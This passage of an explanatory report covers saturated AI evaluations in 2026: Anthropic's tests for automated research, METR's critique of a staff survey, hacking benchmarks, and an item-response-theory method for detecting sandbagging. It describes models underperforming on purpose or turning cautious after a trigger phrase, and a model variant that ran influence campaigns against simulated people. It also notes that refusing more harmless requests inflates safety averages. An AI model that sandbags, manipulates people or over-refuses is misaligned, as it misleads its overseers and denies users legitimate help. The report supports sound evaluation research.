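| Build software that helps a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% |

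Anthropic concluded that the tasks were saturated or nearly so and could no longer rule the ability out. This use of "saturated" is looser than "near a ceiling", since a speed-up has no highest possible value. The two misses in the table were weak evidence against the ability, because an entry-level researcher may never have to write a compiler.

The kernel result depended heavily on the set-up. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about eight hours to reach a 200-fold speed-up and 40 hours to reach a 300-fold one. An evaluator who tested the model only with the company's standard software would have found that it fell just short of the eight-hour mark, although it could pass the 40-hour mark with a different set-up.

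Faulty items can give false reassurance as well. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.2 out of 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, just below a threshold of 22.5. OpenAI's audit had found serious faults in most of the tasks that its o3 model struggled with, so some of these failures may have been the benchmark's fault. (Little depended on this result, because Anthropic had already met the requirements that came with passing.)

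The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of improvements to the software around Opus 4.6 would make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already". It reports that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it gives the final result as none out of 16.

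METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate to show that the risk was very low. The most pessimistic answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Staff could also see from the survey's title and wording that it was meant to help rule the ability in or out. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic followed up only on the alarming answers, so it could correct only mistakes that overstated the ability.

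METR also objected to the question itself, because progress could speed up enormously without full automation. This could happen if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction of research.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests showed limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. This evidence is better than the survey, but much of it became available only after the release.

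Staff estimates of their own productivity have a similar weakness. The 16 employees reported gains of between 30% and 700% from using Opus 4.6, with a median of 100%. METR is sceptical of such estimates because of its randomised trials with software developers. Anthropic later gave a fourfold productivity figure for its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes this as very unlikely if it means the model is as useful as having staff do everything four times as fast.

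### Trials with people

For biological weapons, Anthropic could also use an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a task. In the automated tests, Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the rule-out threshold on all six short computational biology tasks, and it beat human experts on another biology test. But in the trial, experts who worked with it did slightly worse than those who worked with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and made a slightly higher number of critical errors. Their plans still contained mistakes that would have made the plans fail.

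Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next threshold for such weapons, though it called the case less clear than it would like. A trial with people reflects the real danger better than a quiz, since it includes the mistakes people make when they act on a model's advice. But it is slow, and a small difference between two models could easily come from the choice of participants.

### Hacking tests in 2026

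At about the same time, Anthropic described all its hacking tests as saturated and wrote that it could no longer use them to track progress. Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the security challenges in Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each. It scored 66% at the first attempt on CyberGym, in which a model must reproduce known software flaws. That score left room for improvement, but the company's staff had seen the model do things in internal testing that none of these tests captured.

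In April, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges in every trial, according to the newsletter kenhuangus. Opus 4.6 had already scored near the maximum, which left little room for a higher score, although Anthropic (2026) describes "a striking leap" over the older model on many other benchmarks. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public.

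Saturated tests also misled people who compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons found the two about equal at hacking. Epoch AI explains that several of these used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others tested the stronger April version, but on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI considers the April version much better at developing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. On its combined scale of about 15 hacking benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, so the scale alone doesn't establish the size of the gap.

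By July, security companies were dismissing the public tests. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, that the firm's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-run security testing, so it has an interest in this view, but Anthropic's results also support it. US federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for testing leading models, but outsiders can't check secret tests for faulty items.

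Differences between models reappeared on harder tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses four newer hacking tests, including one on finding flaws in open-source software and one on attacking the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests in the card.

### Estimating the speed of AI research

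Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, the new version relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That suits a period when models keep saturating the tests, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken its own rules.

In August Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with less confidence, because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company believed AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes a less certain statement from the private version of the company's risk report, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and adds that METR calculated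 a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

That review was part of a larger study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, for which METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October. The study's main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the company's models climbed this scale before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

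| | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. METR also guesses, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

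Estimates of a change in the speed of progress depend on distances on the scale, which are less reliable than rankings. If a point near the top represented 20% less progress than a point lower down, the main estimate of the speedup would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The index is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic's models improved a lot in a year than that they improved twice as fast as before.

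Outsiders can check only part of this evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for public models alone are also consistent with a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The results for unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain, but nobody outside the company can test those models.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because another expert might have reached a different figure from the same evidence.

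### Should saturation trigger precautions?

One proposal is to take stronger precautions by default whenever a test can no longer rule out a danger. Waiting for proof of danger could be disastrous, and a developer can lift the precautions by building a better test. Anthropic has partly adopted this approach. After Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every more capable model, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether the model had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thinks Anthropic was right to release that model with its existing level of safeguards but that the system for making such decisions "has broken down".

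The argument against a default rule is that it would restrict models because of weak tests. Developers choose early warning tests that models will pass well before they become dangerous. Opus 4.6 passed most of its research tasks, but later evidence suggested that it could not automate research, so the rule would have raised a false alarm. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of harmful manipulation. In the test, the model ran influence campaigns against simulated people. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and no real people took part.

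That objection is strong when the precaution is disruptive, such as withholding a model or blocking legitimate work. For example, Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards will stop some harmless requests. The objection is much weaker against a written risk report or closer monitoring, which cause little disruption if the alarm is false. Letting developers dismiss every high score on a saturated test as inconclusive is also risky. Unless they have to replace the test by some date, a model could become more dangerous without any result counting as evidence of the danger.

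### Item response theory and models that hold back

A test may also wrongly rule out an ability because the model did badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Better statistics could help detect this. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) propose checking for it with the methods that exam boards use to detect cheating. They analysed the answers of up to 192 models to eight benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth.

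The main check flags improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. To test it, the researchers told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some models did so on every item, and others only on one kind of harm or after a trigger phrase. At a threshold that also flagged 10% of honest models, the check caught at least 90% of the selective cases but only 35% of the cases where a model was cautious on every item. Comparing a model's estimated ability with its past results caught 84% of the cases where it was cautious on every item. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each kind of case.

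These models were following an instruction to look safer. A model that had learned to hide its hacking ability might be harder to detect, and the team did not test models trained to evade the checks. The method also needs items of varied difficulty, so it gets little information from a test where every model answers nearly everything correctly.

The team also found that no single "safety" score could summarise the eight benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities, and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise a model's average just by making it refuse more. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report separate abilities, justify the weights in any average, and check whether a new benchmark measures anything the old ones do not.

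On three of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen by adaptive testing estimated a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. Developers could run such short tests throughout training instead of only before a release. But a short test that reproduces a benchmark's score has the same ceiling as the benchmark, and the team warns that such a test does not show whether the score predicts safe behaviour in actual use.
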